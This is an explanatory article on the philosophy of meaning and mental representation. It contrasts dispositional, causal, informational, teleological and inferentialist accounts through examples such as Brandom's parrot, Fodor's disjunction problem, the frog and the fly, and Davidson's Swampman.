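# Does reliably tracking a property give a system meaningful representations? Dispositional, referential and inferentialist accounts

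## What separates detecting a property from meaning it?

Theories of meaning and mental representation try to explain how one thing can be about another, as a word, a thought or a burst of brain activity can be about dogs, next week's weather or the colour red. Many things respond reliably to dogs, weather and redness without seeming to mean anything. Philosophers disagree about what makes a reliable response meaningful. Some look to its causes, some to the purpose it serves, and some to its role in reasoning. A few doubt that there is a sharp line between responding reliably to something and meaning it.

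Four examples illustrate the disagreement. Iron rusts in damp air and stays bright in dry air. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room gets cold. A trained parrot squawks "That's red" at a red card and stays quiet at a green one. A person looks at the red card and says "That's red". The philosopher Robert Brandom uses much the same examples in *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, and supposes for the sake of argument that the parrot squawks exactly when the person would speak. According to Jeremy Wanderer, in *Parrots*, Brandom has several times introduced his whole view of mind and language by asking how the parrot and the person then differ. By hypothesis, they do not differ in accuracy.

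### Responding, tracking and representing

All four have a *differential responsive disposition*, a standing tendency to respond one way when a property is present and another way when it is absent. Brandom thinks nobody has ever denied that knowledge of the world depends on such dispositions, and he calls that claim the trivial thesis of empiricism. He also thinks they are far too common to amount to knowledge. Even the iron has one, since it rusts in one kind of environment and not in another.

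*Tracking* a property means having a state that varies reliably with it over some range of circumstances. A working thermometer tracks the temperature of its own room but not that of the room next door, even if both happen to be at 72°F. Fred Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, explains that the thermometer would not read 72 unless its own room were at 72, whereas the temperature next door could change without affecting the reading. Even a run of readings that matched the temperature next door would therefore not be enough for tracking.

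A system tracks a property reliably only over some range of circumstances. A thermostat with a candle held under it will shut off the heating in a freezing room. Dretske holds that when we say what an instrument registers, we assume that certain background conditions are fixed, such as that the spring has not weakened and nobody is playing a prank. If every conceivable disturbance counted, no instrument would carry information about anything.

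A *representation* is a state that is about something and can be correct or incorrect about it. *Content* is what a representation or sentence expresses or is about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the state or sound that carries content a "vehicle". The parrot's squawk and the person's remark may be nearly identical vehicles, but they may still differ in content, and the squawk may have none.

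*Reference* is the relation between an expression and the object, kind or property it stands for, as "red" stands for a colour. Two expressions can share a reference and still differ in content. In Dretske's example, one man is both a speaker's cousin and Susan's husband, but the belief that he is the speaker's cousin differs from the belief that he is Susan's husband.

### Why the possibility of error matters

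Smoke rising from a forest means fire. Suppose a hiker sees smoke and phones the fire brigade, but the smoke came from a film crew's machine. The smoke didn't mean fire on this occasion, so it wasn't mistaken. The hiker was mistaken, because the hiker's belief was still that the forest was on fire, even though there was no fire.

In *Meaning*, Paul Grice (1957) used this contrast to distinguish *natural meaning* from *non-natural meaning*. Spots that mean measles have natural meaning, so it makes no sense to say that they meant measles but the patient didn't have it. Three rings on a bus bell that mean the bus is full have non-natural meaning, so they can still mean that when the conductor is mistaken and the bus is half empty. Grice offers two further tests. What the bell means can be put in quotation marks ("the bus is full"), which doesn't work for the spots. There is also somebody, the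 conductor, who meant something by the rings or at least should have.

Dretske's theory of information gives natural meaning something close to an exact form. On his definition a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* just when

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1,

where *k* is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol left only if, given the reading, the probability of there being petrol left is 1. He insists on 1 partly because anything lower seems to fall short of knowledge: someone who draws a ball blind from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not thereby know that it is red. It follows at once that there is no such thing as false information. Dretske welcomes that result for information, and he sees that it makes information alone unfit to be belief, since beliefs have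 to be capable of getting things wrong.

Weakening the definition of indication does little to explain misrepresentation. In a weaker version that the Open Encyclopedia describes, A indicates B if A makes B more probable, so dark clouds indicate rain even on days when none falls. But the clouds do not misrepresent the weather on those days, because they did make rain more probable.

A system needs something more than detection to mean a property, and *Use and usability* (2026), a paper on concepts of representation across philosophy and the sciences, illustrates two candidates. Suppose a face-like object triggers the same activity as a real face in the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. If we consider only the information the activity carries, there is no error, because that information is that a face or something face-like is there. There is an error if we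 assume that the system's task is to pick out faces. There can also be one if we count only the information that a fairly simple reader could extract from the activity, since even the best such reader will sometimes mistake a face-like object for a face. Either assumption needs a defence. The gap between detecting a property and meaning it also gives rise to the disjunction problem, the difficulty of saying why a signal caused by both dogs and foxes means "dog" and not "dog or fox".

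### Original and derived meaning

On Dretske's definition, a fuel gauge stuck at half full carries no information about the petrol, true or false, so it is not a case of false natural meaning. If the tank is empty, the driver can still call the gauge wrong because people gave it a job and it is failing to do it. Dretske makes the point with maps. A patch of blue ink means that there is water at a certain place, whether or not there is, because blue ink has that role in how people make and read maps. A careless map-maker can therefore show a lake where there is none.

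Philosophers call meaning of this kind *derived*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the examples of the percent sign and the red octagon at a road junction, which get their meaning from collective arrangements. Thoughts seem not to need such arrangements, since people could presumably think about percentages before they had agreed on a sign for them. If so, thoughts have *original* meaning (also called "underived" or "intrinsic"). Like a gauge, the squawking parrot can mean something to its audience without meaning anything to itself, because a listener who knows how reliable the bird is can infer that something red is nearby.

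The contrast between original and derived meaning differs from Grice's contrast between natural and non-natural meaning. The meaning of the bus bell is both non-natural and derived. Causal theorists usually assume that the meaning of a thought is non-natural, because the thought can be false, but original, because nobody conferred that meaning on it. *Natural Meaning for Natural Language* argues that devices which display information in conventional symbols also blur the line between natural signs and language. For example, the "72" on a digital thermometer is both a lawful effect of the temperature and a numeral.

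Grice analyzed non-natural meaning in terms of speakers' intentions. Roughly, a person means something by an utterance if she intends it to produce a belief in an audience, and intends the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce it. Showing a man a photograph of his wife with a lover fails the second condition, because the photograph would have persuaded him even if he had found it by accident, whereas a drawing of the scene persuades him only if he takes it as an attempt to inform him and not as a doodle. Grice had first rejected the idea that a sign's meaning is its tendency to be produced by a belief and to produce one in others. People put on a tail coat when they think they are going to a dance, and onlookers infer that they are, but putting on the coat is not a way of saying so. Grice's analysis is limited because it relies on intentions, which are already about things,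 and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, he did not try to explain where their content comes from.

Philosophers dispute whether anything has original meaning. Daniel Dennett's *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) describes a drinks machine whose coin tester enters a state, Q, when someone inserts an American quarter or one of some worthless slugs. The machine counts as a quarter-detector that errs about slugs, rather than a faultless detector of quarters-or-slugs, only because of what its designers, owners and users intend. If it is shipped to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight and dimensions, American quarters count as the slugs because the new owner has different purposes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor told Dennett that the case was irrelevant, since artefacts have only derived meaning anyway. Dennett concluded instead that the same rules of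 interpretation apply to people, and that no deeper fact settles what a person's state really means.

Dennett counted Fodor, Dretske and John Searle as opponents, and Ruth Millikan, W. V. Quine and Wilfrid Sellars as allies. This division does not match theories of meaning neatly, since Dretske and Millikan both explain representation by appeal to function.

### Three questions about the same squawk

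Asking whether the parrot "means" anything combines the questions of whether some state inside it represents redness, whether the expression "That's red" has a meaning, and whether the parrot understands the expression. People often confuse these questions, but a "yes" to one does not settle the others.

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, wrote that machines as simple as thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". He held that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, answered that any theory on which thermostats have beliefs is false for that very reason, and that people talk this way about tools only because tools are extensions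 of human purposes. The two are partly addressing different questions, since McCarthy gives conditions for using the word "belief" and Searle wants to know what is really in the device.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers a more usable test. A state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. Tree rings carry information about the tree's age, but as the Open Encyclopedia observes, nothing in the tree uses them. The bending metal strip in an old thermostat meets the first two conditions, because it carries information about temperature and operates the switch. The third is less clear. If a candle heats the strip, it is hard to say whether the strip misrepresents the temperature of the room or correctly registers the warm air around it, and harder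 still without considering what people want thermostats for.

Whether a system has internal representations is a separate question from what words mean. Many researchers believe that the activity of certain cells in a rat's brain represents places, though rats have no words. A speaker can also produce a meaningful sentence without understanding it, as when a tourist reads a request in Hungarian from a phrase book without knowing what she has asked for.

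Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment also separates understanding from the meaning of signs. He imagined himself in a locked room, following English instructions for matching Chinese characters by shape, until his written answers were as good as a native speaker's. The characters mean something to the people outside, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Some critics reply that the whole system of man and rule book understands Chinese, but they can agree that the man does not. One can also have a mind of sorts without understanding language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions a possible robot that has beliefs and desires at about the level of a dog's but understands no natural language.

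### What the main accounts imply about the parrot

Dispositional accounts explain meaning in terms of standing tendencies to respond. If the parrot squawks "That's red" when and only when something red is in view, over a suitable range of conditions, the squawk means, at least in a basic way, that something red is there. The person has many more tendencies involving the word, such as fetching the red card on request and taking back her remark if the lighting turns out to be strange. A dispositionalist can say that these tendencies make her word richer or its meaning more definite, so that the difference between her and the parrot is one of degree.

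On a referential account, meaning depends on a relation between an expression and what it stands for. The parrot's response has a meaning if it connects with redness in the right way, and a creature could have that connection without being able to reason about colours. Causal theories are one version, based on the idea that a symbol means dogs because dogs cause it, with some restriction on which causes count. Causal theorists usually apply this idea first to thoughts and treat public language separately, so one of them could hold that a state in the parrot's brain represents red and still deny that its squawk is the English word "red".

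Inferentialists hold that a response has content only through the claims it follows from, the claims that follow from it and the claims it rules out. The parrot does not treat "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet", as a reason to call the card coloured, or as ruling out "That's green". Brandom, building on an argument by Sellars, concludes that the squawk means nothing to the parrot. A person who says the same words commits herself to a claim, and others can ask her for reasons.

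Teleological accounts do not fit neatly into any of these categories. They add a function to the causal story, and the function supplies a standard that the state can fail to meet. Stephen Stich, setting out Dretske's theory of belief, describes how conditioning could create such a function. An internal state comes to cause a movement because it indicates some property, and from then on its function is to indicate that property. A parrot that gets a nut for squawking at red cards seems to be such a case. On this theory, the trained bird might have a representation of red that it lacked before training, even if its eyes responded to red all along.

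On other teleological accounts, a signal's content depends on how its receivers respond. *Teleosemantics* discusses monkeys that run up trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. On this account, a call is true when the hearers' response would help them survive in the circumstances. If no other bird responds to "That's red", it is not obvious that the squawk has any content by this test.

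Some accounts are mixed, including Brandom's treatment of colour words. For him, a report that something is red requires both a reliable response to red things, which the parrot already has, and a place in reasoning.

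## Can the causes or history of a signal settle what it represents?

A photograph of Judy may look equally like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was the one in front of the camera. Dennis Stampe drew attention to cases of this kind in a 1977 paper, from which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces recent causal theories of thought. Causal theorists hope to explain in a similar way how a brain state can be about dogs. They require that the explanation not rely on anything that already has meaning, such as a teacher's intentions, and many of their proposals have trouble meeting this condition.

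### The crude causal theory

The simplest causal theory holds that a mental state R represents that an F is present if and only if R is always caused by the presence of an F. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls this the crude causal theory. Suppose a brain state, X, occurs in someone when she sees a dog, and we want to say that X means "dog". One evening she sees a fox, and it also causes X. On the crude theory, X cannot mean "dog", because dogs are not its only cause. It has to mean something like "dog or fox", so she was right about the fox. The theory therefore cannot allow for mistakes, because whatever causes an apparent mistake becomes part of what the state means. This is the disjunction problem, and its best-known statement is Jerry Fodor's, from 1984.

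Besides foxes, unwanted causes of X might include LSD, an electrode in the brain, and the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" When the question sets off X, we want X to mean "dog" even though no dog is nearby and nobody has mistaken the question for one.

Dretske's 1981 theory replaces bare causation with information, which he defines as requiring a probability of 1. Besides the link with knowledge, he has two reasons for rejecting a lower figure. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could make it 0.91 probable that an animal is a dog and 0.91 probable that it is brown, but less than 0.9 probable that it is a brown dog. The signal would then carry both pieces of information separately but not together. Information could also be lost along a chain of signals. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C might make A only about 0.83 probable. Dretske thinks a perfect copy of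 a perfect copy should lose nothing, and he calls this the xerox principle.

Under so strict a standard, even a few foxes change what information X carries. Suppose dogs cause 97 of every 100 occurrences of X and foxes cause the other three. Given X, the probability that a dog is there is 0.97, so X does not carry the information that a dog is there. The probability that a dog or a fox is there is 1, so X does carry the information that one or the other is there. If meaning were just information, X would mean "dog or fox".

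A signal also carries too much information for all of it to be its meaning. The sound of a doorbell carries the information that the bell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that somebody is pressing the button. But a person can believe that the bell is ringing without having any belief about the button. Cohen, in *Information and Content*, explains how Dretske selects one piece of information as the content. One fact is "nested" in another if the second carries the information that the first holds. A signal's content is the information it carries that is not nested in anything else it carries. The pressing is nested in the ringing, so it is not part of the content. Oddly, if two properties always occur together as a matter of law, each is nested in the other, so this rule implies that the signal cannot mean either.

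### The dog, the retinal image or the nerve signal

When someone sees a dog, light from the dog forms an image on her retina, the retina sends signals along the optic nerve, and eventually some state X occurs. The dog, the image and the nerve signals are all causes of X. We have good reason to think that X is about the dog, since people who see a dog direct their behavior at the dog, for example by patting it, and not at their retinas. But a theory of content should explain why X is about the dog, and the fact that the dog causes X doesn't explain this, because the image and the nerve signals cause X too.

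Dretske's nesting rule seems, if anything, to favour the near end of the causal chain. If X guaranteed a particular retinal image, and that image guaranteed a dog, then the dog would be nested in the image. One reply is that dogs produce a huge variety of images, and X does not guarantee any one of them. But X might still guarantee that some image from a long list has occurred, which creates a second disjunction problem, with images in place of animals.

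The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons why both problems remain even if we count only what causes X in normal conditions. This restriction would exclude foxes in the dark and people on LSD, much as we read tree rings as years although a very bad year may not produce a ring. But retinal images cause X in good light as well as bad. It is also unclear why X should mean "dog" and not "dog in good light". Even if X does mean "dog" in good light, we need a reason to think that it still means "dog" at night, when we could equally say that it means "dog or fox".

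Cohen adds that good conditions for seeing something depend on what it is. A microscope helps us see a paramecium but makes it harder to see an aardvark. So we would apparently have to know what a state is about before we could say which conditions are right for it, but the theory was supposed to use those conditions to explain what the state is about.

### Dretske's learning period and Fodor's fox

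Dretske's own solution in 1981 was that a signal's content depends only on the information it carries while someone is learning to use it. Suppose a teacher shows a child dogs, close up and in good light, and corrects her until X occurs only for dogs. X then means "dog". If a fox at dusk sets off X after the lessons are over, X is false, because its meaning is already settled.

Fodor objected that this ignores what the child would have done during the lessons. Suppose the lessons end on Friday and she takes a fox for a dog on Saturday. If the same fox had walked past on Thursday, it would have caused X then too. So we have as much reason to say that she learned a signal for dogs or foxes as that she learned a signal for dogs. If the theory rules out foxes because the teacher wanted her to learn about dogs, it explains the content of the child's thoughts by the content of the teacher's.

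This seems a particularly serious objection to Dretske, who decides what information a thermometer carries by asking what it would have read in other circumstances. By the same standard, it matters that a fox would have set off X, even if no fox came near the child. Dretske might say that the absence of foxes was a background condition of the lessons, just as we take for granted that a gauge's spring is sound. But somebody who took different conditions for granted would get a different meaning for X, and nothing about the child seems to make one choice correct.

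The idea of a learning period has other difficulties. Children use a word both correctly and incorrectly for a long time, and there is no clear point at which they stop learning it. Some perceptual states may be innate rather than learned, and presumably they can be wrong too. Barry Loewer pointed out that a child can learn the word "aardvark" entirely from pictures. Dretske's account would then wrongly imply that the word means pictures of aardvarks.

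### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor instead tried to explain what a signal means by its causes, without its history. In his account, foxes set off the signal X only because a person mistakes them for dogs, which also set it off. If dogs stopped causing X, foxes would stop too, but dogs would still cause X if foxes stopped, perhaps because the person had learned to tell them apart. Fodor proposed that a signal means the cause on which its other causes depend in this one-sided way.

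He intended this for the symbols of "Mentalese", a language of thought that he believed people are born with, and not directly for English words. The laws he had in mind are like those of geology, which hold when other things are equal. With dogs as the example, his theory is that X means "dog" if:

1. It is a law that dogs cause X.
2. If anything else causes X, the law that it does so depends asymmetrically on the law that dogs do.
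3. This dependence holds at a single time, and is not a matter of which connection came first.

To define asymmetric dependence, let D be the law that dogs cause X and F the law that foxes cause X. Write "A □→ B" for "if A were the case, B would be the case". Then F depends asymmetrically on D when

¬D □→ ¬F, and ¬F □→ D.

Both hold in the example, so X means "dog" and is false when a fox causes it. X does not mean "dog or fox", because the law that dogs or foxes cause X would fail if the law about dogs did. The question about Fido causes X only because dogs already do, so the theory treats that case in the same way.

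Fodor needs the third condition because of cases like Pavlov's experiments. A dog salivates at a bell only because it first salivated at food, but its salivation doesn't mean "food". The condition also helps him answer the case of the child with the picture book. She learned from pictures first, but Fodor thinks that once she has the concept, pictures make her think of aardvarks only because aardvarks would.

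His conditions vary a little between versions. In Cohen's version, dogs must actually have caused X at some time. In the version given in Aydede (1997), *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy*, things other than dogs must actually have caused it.

#### Is the dependence really one-sided?

Hilary Putnam's *A Theory of Reference* raises doubts about Fodor's account. Pictures of cats make people say "cat", and Fodor has to hold that cats would still do so even if the pictures didn't. But Putnam argues that the smallest change to the world that would stop pictures from having this effect is perhaps that most people had no idea what cats look like. In that case, cats wouldn't make them say "cat" either. Putnam thinks Fodor could avoid this problem by requiring only that cats sometimes cause people to say the word, since a few biologists would presumably still recognise one.

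Putnam's example of soldiers is harder to answer. Impostors in uniform make people say "soldier". Putnam argues that if they didn't, it would most likely be because "soldier" meant something else, and then real soldiers wouldn't make people say it either. Everyone becoming infallible at spotting impostors would be a much bigger change to the world. Fodor can reply that he was talking about symbols in the brain, not English words, but the same question arises about those symbols, and our intuitions about them are even less reliable.

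#### Circularity

Putnam says that before answering what would happen if cats did not cause people to say "cat", he would want to know what situation the questioner had in mind. If it is one where the word refers to something else, he can work out the rest, but Fodor cannot describe the situation that way because he is trying to explain reference.

Other critics have asked what could make one causal connection depend on another in the way Fodor needs. X is presumably some electrical and chemical event in the brain. It is hard to see why foxes could produce that event only because dogs can, unless it is because X already means "dog". And a well-placed electrode could produce it even if dogs could not, which seems to violate the second condition.

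Fodor's main reply was that his conditions were sufficient for meaning, not necessary. He wanted to show how a purely physical thing could mean something, and did not think he also had to show that human thoughts get their meaning this way. Cohen notes that Fodor sometimes also treated asymmetric dependence as a basic fact about laws, which we need not explain in terms of what would happen if a law failed. Both replies weaken the theory. If Fodor's conditions are only sufficient, we still don't know why any actual thought is about dogs. If the dependence is basic, it is very hard to check whether it holds in a given case.

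#### Causal intermediaries

Suppose, unrealistically, that every dog produces the same retinal image and that dogs cause X only by producing it. If the image stopped causing X, dogs would also stop causing X. But if dogs came to look different, they would stop causing X, while the old image would still cause it. By Fodor's conditions, X therefore means the image.

In reality, dogs look and sound many different ways, so no single image has this privileged position. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the connection with dogs isn't the basic one either. If all dogs came to look and sound unfamiliar, they would stop causing X, but each of the old sights and sounds would still cause it. There may be no basic connection at all, in which case Fodor's conditions don't give X any meaning.

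#### Properties that always occur together

Wherever there is an aardvark, there is also an undetached aardvark part, such as a leg still on the animal. (The example adapts one about rabbits that W. V. Quine used to argue that no fact settles how to translate a foreign word.) If aardvarks cause a symbol, undetached aardvark parts cause it too. Since neither can occur without the other, neither causal law could fail while the other held. Fodor therefore cannot use an asymmetry between the laws to settle whether the symbol represents aardvarks or their undetached parts.

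In 1994 Fodor answered that we can settle what a symbol refers to from the inferences people make with thoughts containing it. For example, a person who sees one animal and concludes that there is one of whatever the symbol stands for is presumably not thinking about the animal's parts. Cohen reports that critics doubt whether this works in general. Even if it does, it is a significant concession, because Fodor had wanted to explain what each symbol refers to by its own causal connection with the world, and this answer also relies on inference.

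A related difficulty concerns different things that people cannot tell apart. Aydede imagines two communities in different parts of a wood, before modern chemistry and with no way to reach each other. One has H2O, and the other has a liquid that looks and tastes the same and that only a modern laboratory could distinguish from H2O. Fodor held that their thoughts about "water" are about different liquids. Aydede replies that if only dispositions count, as Fodor says, both communities should be thinking about "H2O or the other liquid", since their members would respond to either liquid in the same way. Aydede suggests that perhaps we should accept this result.

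### Adding a function

The height of the mercury in a simple thermometer depends on both temperature and atmospheric pressure. The same tube could measure either, but it counts as a thermometer because its function is to measure temperature. Several philosophers have tried to solve the disjunction problem by finding functions in the brain. This approach could also provide a standard of correctness beyond a creature's dispositions to respond, and Saul Kripke's sceptical argument is a reason to think that dispositions alone cannot provide one.

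Unlike a thermometer, a heart doesn't get its function from people. Most of these philosophers favour the view that hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood, which led natural selection to preserve hearts. An organ can have a function that it fails to perform. For example, a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can no longer secrete any. Likewise, a brain state could have the function of indicating dogs and yet sometimes occur when there are none. Teleological (or "teleosemantic") theories use this possibility of failure to explain how a state can misrepresent.

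In 1986 Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and immediately raised a problem for it. *Magnetic Navigation in Bacteria* (1981) describes aquatic bacteria with tiny internal compasses. The earth's magnetic field slopes downwards, so by swimming along it they reach the mud, where there is little of the oxygen that harms them. A bar magnet can lead them up towards the surface, where they die. If the compass has the function of indicating where there is little oxygen, this looks like a simple case of misrepresentation. But its function may instead be to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. In that case it works perfectly even beside the magnet, and the bacteria die through bad luck rather than misrepresentation.

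Giving the bacteria another way to find the mud, such as a light sensor, wouldn't settle what their internal state represents, because the state might then have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light". Dretske therefore suggested that only creatures that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing have determinate representations, since there is no fixed list of nearby causes that their states could have the function of indicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this seems to rule out error in innate perceptual systems. By 1988 Dretske had apparently dropped the requirement, at least as a general one.

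### What does the frog's brain represent?

A frog flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Most of them are flies, which are food. The brain state that triggers the flick might represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing. The difference matters when someone rolls a lead pellet past the frog and it swallows the pellet. The frog has made a mistake if the state means "food", but not if it means "small dark moving thing".

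Fodor argued that evolution cannot settle whether a frog is snapping at flies or at small dark moving things. If all the small dark moving things in the pond are flies, the frog eats the same meals either way. Either description, he wrote, is "equally OK with Darwin." If there are no pellets in the pond, we could even say that the frog's state means "fly or pellet."

The problem would arise even without this perfect coincidence. Natural selection favoured the frog's visual system because responding to small dark moving things helped the frog catch them, which fed it and helped it survive. We can describe the system's function in terms of any stage in this sequence.

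#### Millikan: the content depends on the user

In Ruth Millikan's account, every representation passes from a producer to a user, which she calls a "consumer". When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving helped their ancestors when there was danger, and otherwise wasted energy. So the slap means that there is danger here and now. To find the content of a signal, we ask what its users do in response and what conditions explain why that response succeeded in the past.

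Signals of one kind usually belong to a system. In a honeybee's waggle dance, the length and direction of the run correspond to the distance and direction of nectar, and the other bees set off accordingly. Millikan can therefore say what a dance means even if no bee has danced it before.

In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the mechanism that controls the tongue is the user. The user's function is to feed the frog, and it succeeded in the past because food was present when the signal occurred. The signal therefore means "frog food". The same reasoning solves the problem of the causal chain, since neither light nor a retinal image will feed a frog. Millikan also doesn't need Dretske's probability of 1, because the signal only has to have coincided with food often enough to explain why frogs like this exist.

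Critics complain that this makes the content absurdly detailed. Snapping didn't help a frog if the fly was infected or a crow was waiting nearby, so perhaps the signal means "food that is not infected, with no crow about". Millikan replies that the frog's eyes receive no information about infections or crows, so the visual system cannot have the function of producing signals that match such conditions. This is plausible, but it relies on the producer of the signal as well as the user.

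Paul Pietroski raises a different worry with an imaginary species, the kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs when they see something red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the kimu with the mutation survive because they are up the hill. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf here. Pietroski thinks it obviously means that something is red. He says that if a red flag were planted among a crowd of snorf, these kimu would run to join them.

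Millikan accepts this result of her theory. She replies that a state may represent something other than the property that causes it. She thinks a tortoise can represent something as food although it cannot see that it is nutritious. This may be right about the tortoise, but it is harder to believe of the kimu, who may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one.

#### Neander: the content depends on the detector

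Karen Neander looks instead at what the detecting mechanism has the function of responding to. A system can respond only to properties that affect it, and the frog's visual system is sensitive to size, darkness and movement, but not to nutritional value. Selection could not have favoured it for a sensitivity it never had, so on her theory the frog's state means roughly "small dark moving thing", and the kimu's means "red".

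The light that reaches the eye also affects the visual system, and Neander needs to explain why the frog doesn't represent the light. Her theory is that a perceptual state R represents C, and not some nearer cause P, if:

1. natural selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
2. if selection also favoured it for producing R in response to P, that was because responding to P was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

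Frogs respond to patterns of light as a way of responding to objects, not the other way round. This one-sided relation plays a similar role to Fodor's asymmetric dependence, but it comes from the history of the mechanism, so Neander does not need to speculate about what would happen if a law of nature failed.

On her theory, the frog that swallows a pellet has not misperceived anything. Frogs can still make mistakes, since those with certain kinds of brain damage try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own legs, which are neither food nor small dark moving things. For the bacteria, a user-based account like Millikan's implies that the compass is wrong beside the bar magnet, because the bacteria needed to reach mud with little oxygen, while a detector-based account implies that it is right, because it responds only to the magnetic field.

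#### Can we choose between them?

Neander argues that scientists need her kind of content to explain how a frog sees. In mainstream theories of vision, the brain first represents surface features such as size and movement, and only afterwards anything that depends on them, such as whether an object is edible. It would be strange if the frog represented "food" without representing anything about how the food looks. This is a good reason to prefer her account of early perception, but it doesn't show that the account covers thought in general. Millikan pointed out that people think about tomorrow even though tomorrow has never caused such a thought. Neander can reply that this thought is not a perception, but then some other theory has to explain it.

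Both theories give definite answers about the frog, so Fodor was wrong if he meant that no theory based on selection could do so. But they give different answers from the same evolutionary history, and that history does not settle which theory to use. Other philosophers have defended the answers "fly" and "small, dark, moving frog food". Dennett accepts that there is no precise answer, and Karl Bergman thinks this would explain why philosophers keep disagreeing. Frogs may not have states as precise as the English phrases we use to describe them.

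According to *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on a philosophers' blog, three philosophers with connections to Rutgers University said it was accepted wisdom there that this line of research had failed, because nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The blogger thought the research had made important progress.

Another objection applies to Dretske, Fodor and Millikan. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, points out that there may be no colours. Objects might reflect light in various ways without having the colours we see them as having. Our experiences of red would then be wrong in the same way every time. Tracking theories have difficulty allowing for this, because if nothing has ever been red, redness cannot have caused a state or helped anyone's ancestors to survive. Mendelovici's objection is that a theory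 of representation shouldn't settle in advance whether colours are an illusion, so it doesn't depend on showing that they are.

### Functions that come from learning

Natural selection may explain how frogs detect prey, but people also think about cars and film stars, which no brain state evolved to detect. Fodor doubted that selection acts on individual mental representations, since brains are so flexible and vary so much between animals. For this reason, most defenders of teleological theories say that learning can create functions too.

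The parrot that gets nuts for squawking at red cards fits Dretske's 1988 theory, on which conditioning can give a state its function. He held that some kind of learning is necessary for content that can explain behaviour. The theory also gives him a better answer to the fox that would have fooled the child on Thursday. Only what actually happened during learning can explain why a state gained control over her behaviour, so a fox that never appeared can't be part of the explanation. But the answer is incomplete, because if every dog she met had a doggy shape, we can still ask whether the state gained control because it indicated dogs or that shape.

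Millikan extends functions to new cases differently. An octopus changes colour to match its surroundings. On a seabed that no octopus has visited before, it may produce a pattern that no octopus has produced before. The pattern still has the function of hiding the octopus there, and it gets this function from the mechanism that produced it. Similarly, if people evolved a mechanism for learning to recognise faces, a state that it produces can have the function of recognising a particular person, even though that person played no part in human evolution.

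Nicholas Shea's *varitel semantics*, which he set out in a book in 2018, combines several of these ideas. He thinks that a system has representations when three things are true of it:

- It produces some outcome robustly, which means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.
- Something has stabilised that outcome. This may be natural selection, learning, or the contribution that the outcome has made to the system's own survival.
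- It produces the outcome by means of internal states that stand in useful relations to the world. They may carry information about things outside, or the relations among them may mirror relations among things outside, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground.

A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails the first condition, while one that also closes them when the light changes barely passes. Shea's theory does not require dividing a system into a producer and a user, which is an advantage with brains because their parts are so interconnected. It also lets design replace stabilisation, so it could apply to artefacts, possibly including language models. Because it determines content much as Millikan's theory does, it may share the problem of assigning overly detailed contents.

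Tyler Burge objects that teleological theories imply that representations are almost everywhere. Millikan's seems to imply that every living thing has them, and Shea's that many plants and bacteria do. Burge argues that we gain nothing by saying that a bacterium represents the mud, because we can explain its behaviour without psychology. He would reserve representation for creatures whose senses have "constancy mechanisms", such as those that let us see a person as the same size as she walks away. Peter Schulte has suggested adding this requirement to a teleological theory. That would exclude the bacteria and make the disagreement over the bar magnet irrelevant. Shea and others reply that attributing contents to simple systems does help to explain what they do.

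### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of himself formed by a chance collision of particles. Swampman meets Davidson's friends, who notice nothing odd and take the sounds it makes for interesting remarks about philosophy. But it has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If functions depend on history, no part of Swampman has a function, and most teleological theories imply that it has no beliefs, perceptions or desires. Davidson presented the case as a possible objection to his own theory of content, which also relied on history, though not on functions.

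Many people find it incredible that Swampman would have no thoughts. Fodor thought it obvious that Swampman would think that it was Wednesday and that water is wet, because Swampman has all of Davidson's dispositions and "it's the counterfactuals that count for content". But a newly formed Swampman doesn't meet the conditions in the version of Fodor's theory that requires dogs to have actually caused X, since nothing outside its brain has yet caused anything in it. Fodor could say again that his conditions are only sufficient, but conditions that Swampman doesn't meet give us no reason to think that it has thoughts.

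In defence of teleological theories, Neander suggests that we are misled by how well organised Swampman is. In nature, nothing as intricate as its eyes arises without selection or design, so we automatically assume that they are for seeing. This is quite convincing about eyes, but less so about thoughts, because Swampman might also be conscious. If it has a sensation of red, something presumably seems red to it, and that state is already about something. In reply, Dretske was prepared to deny that consciousness depends only on what is going on inside a creature at the time. Neander and David Papineau have suggested instead that a creature could be conscious without representing anything.

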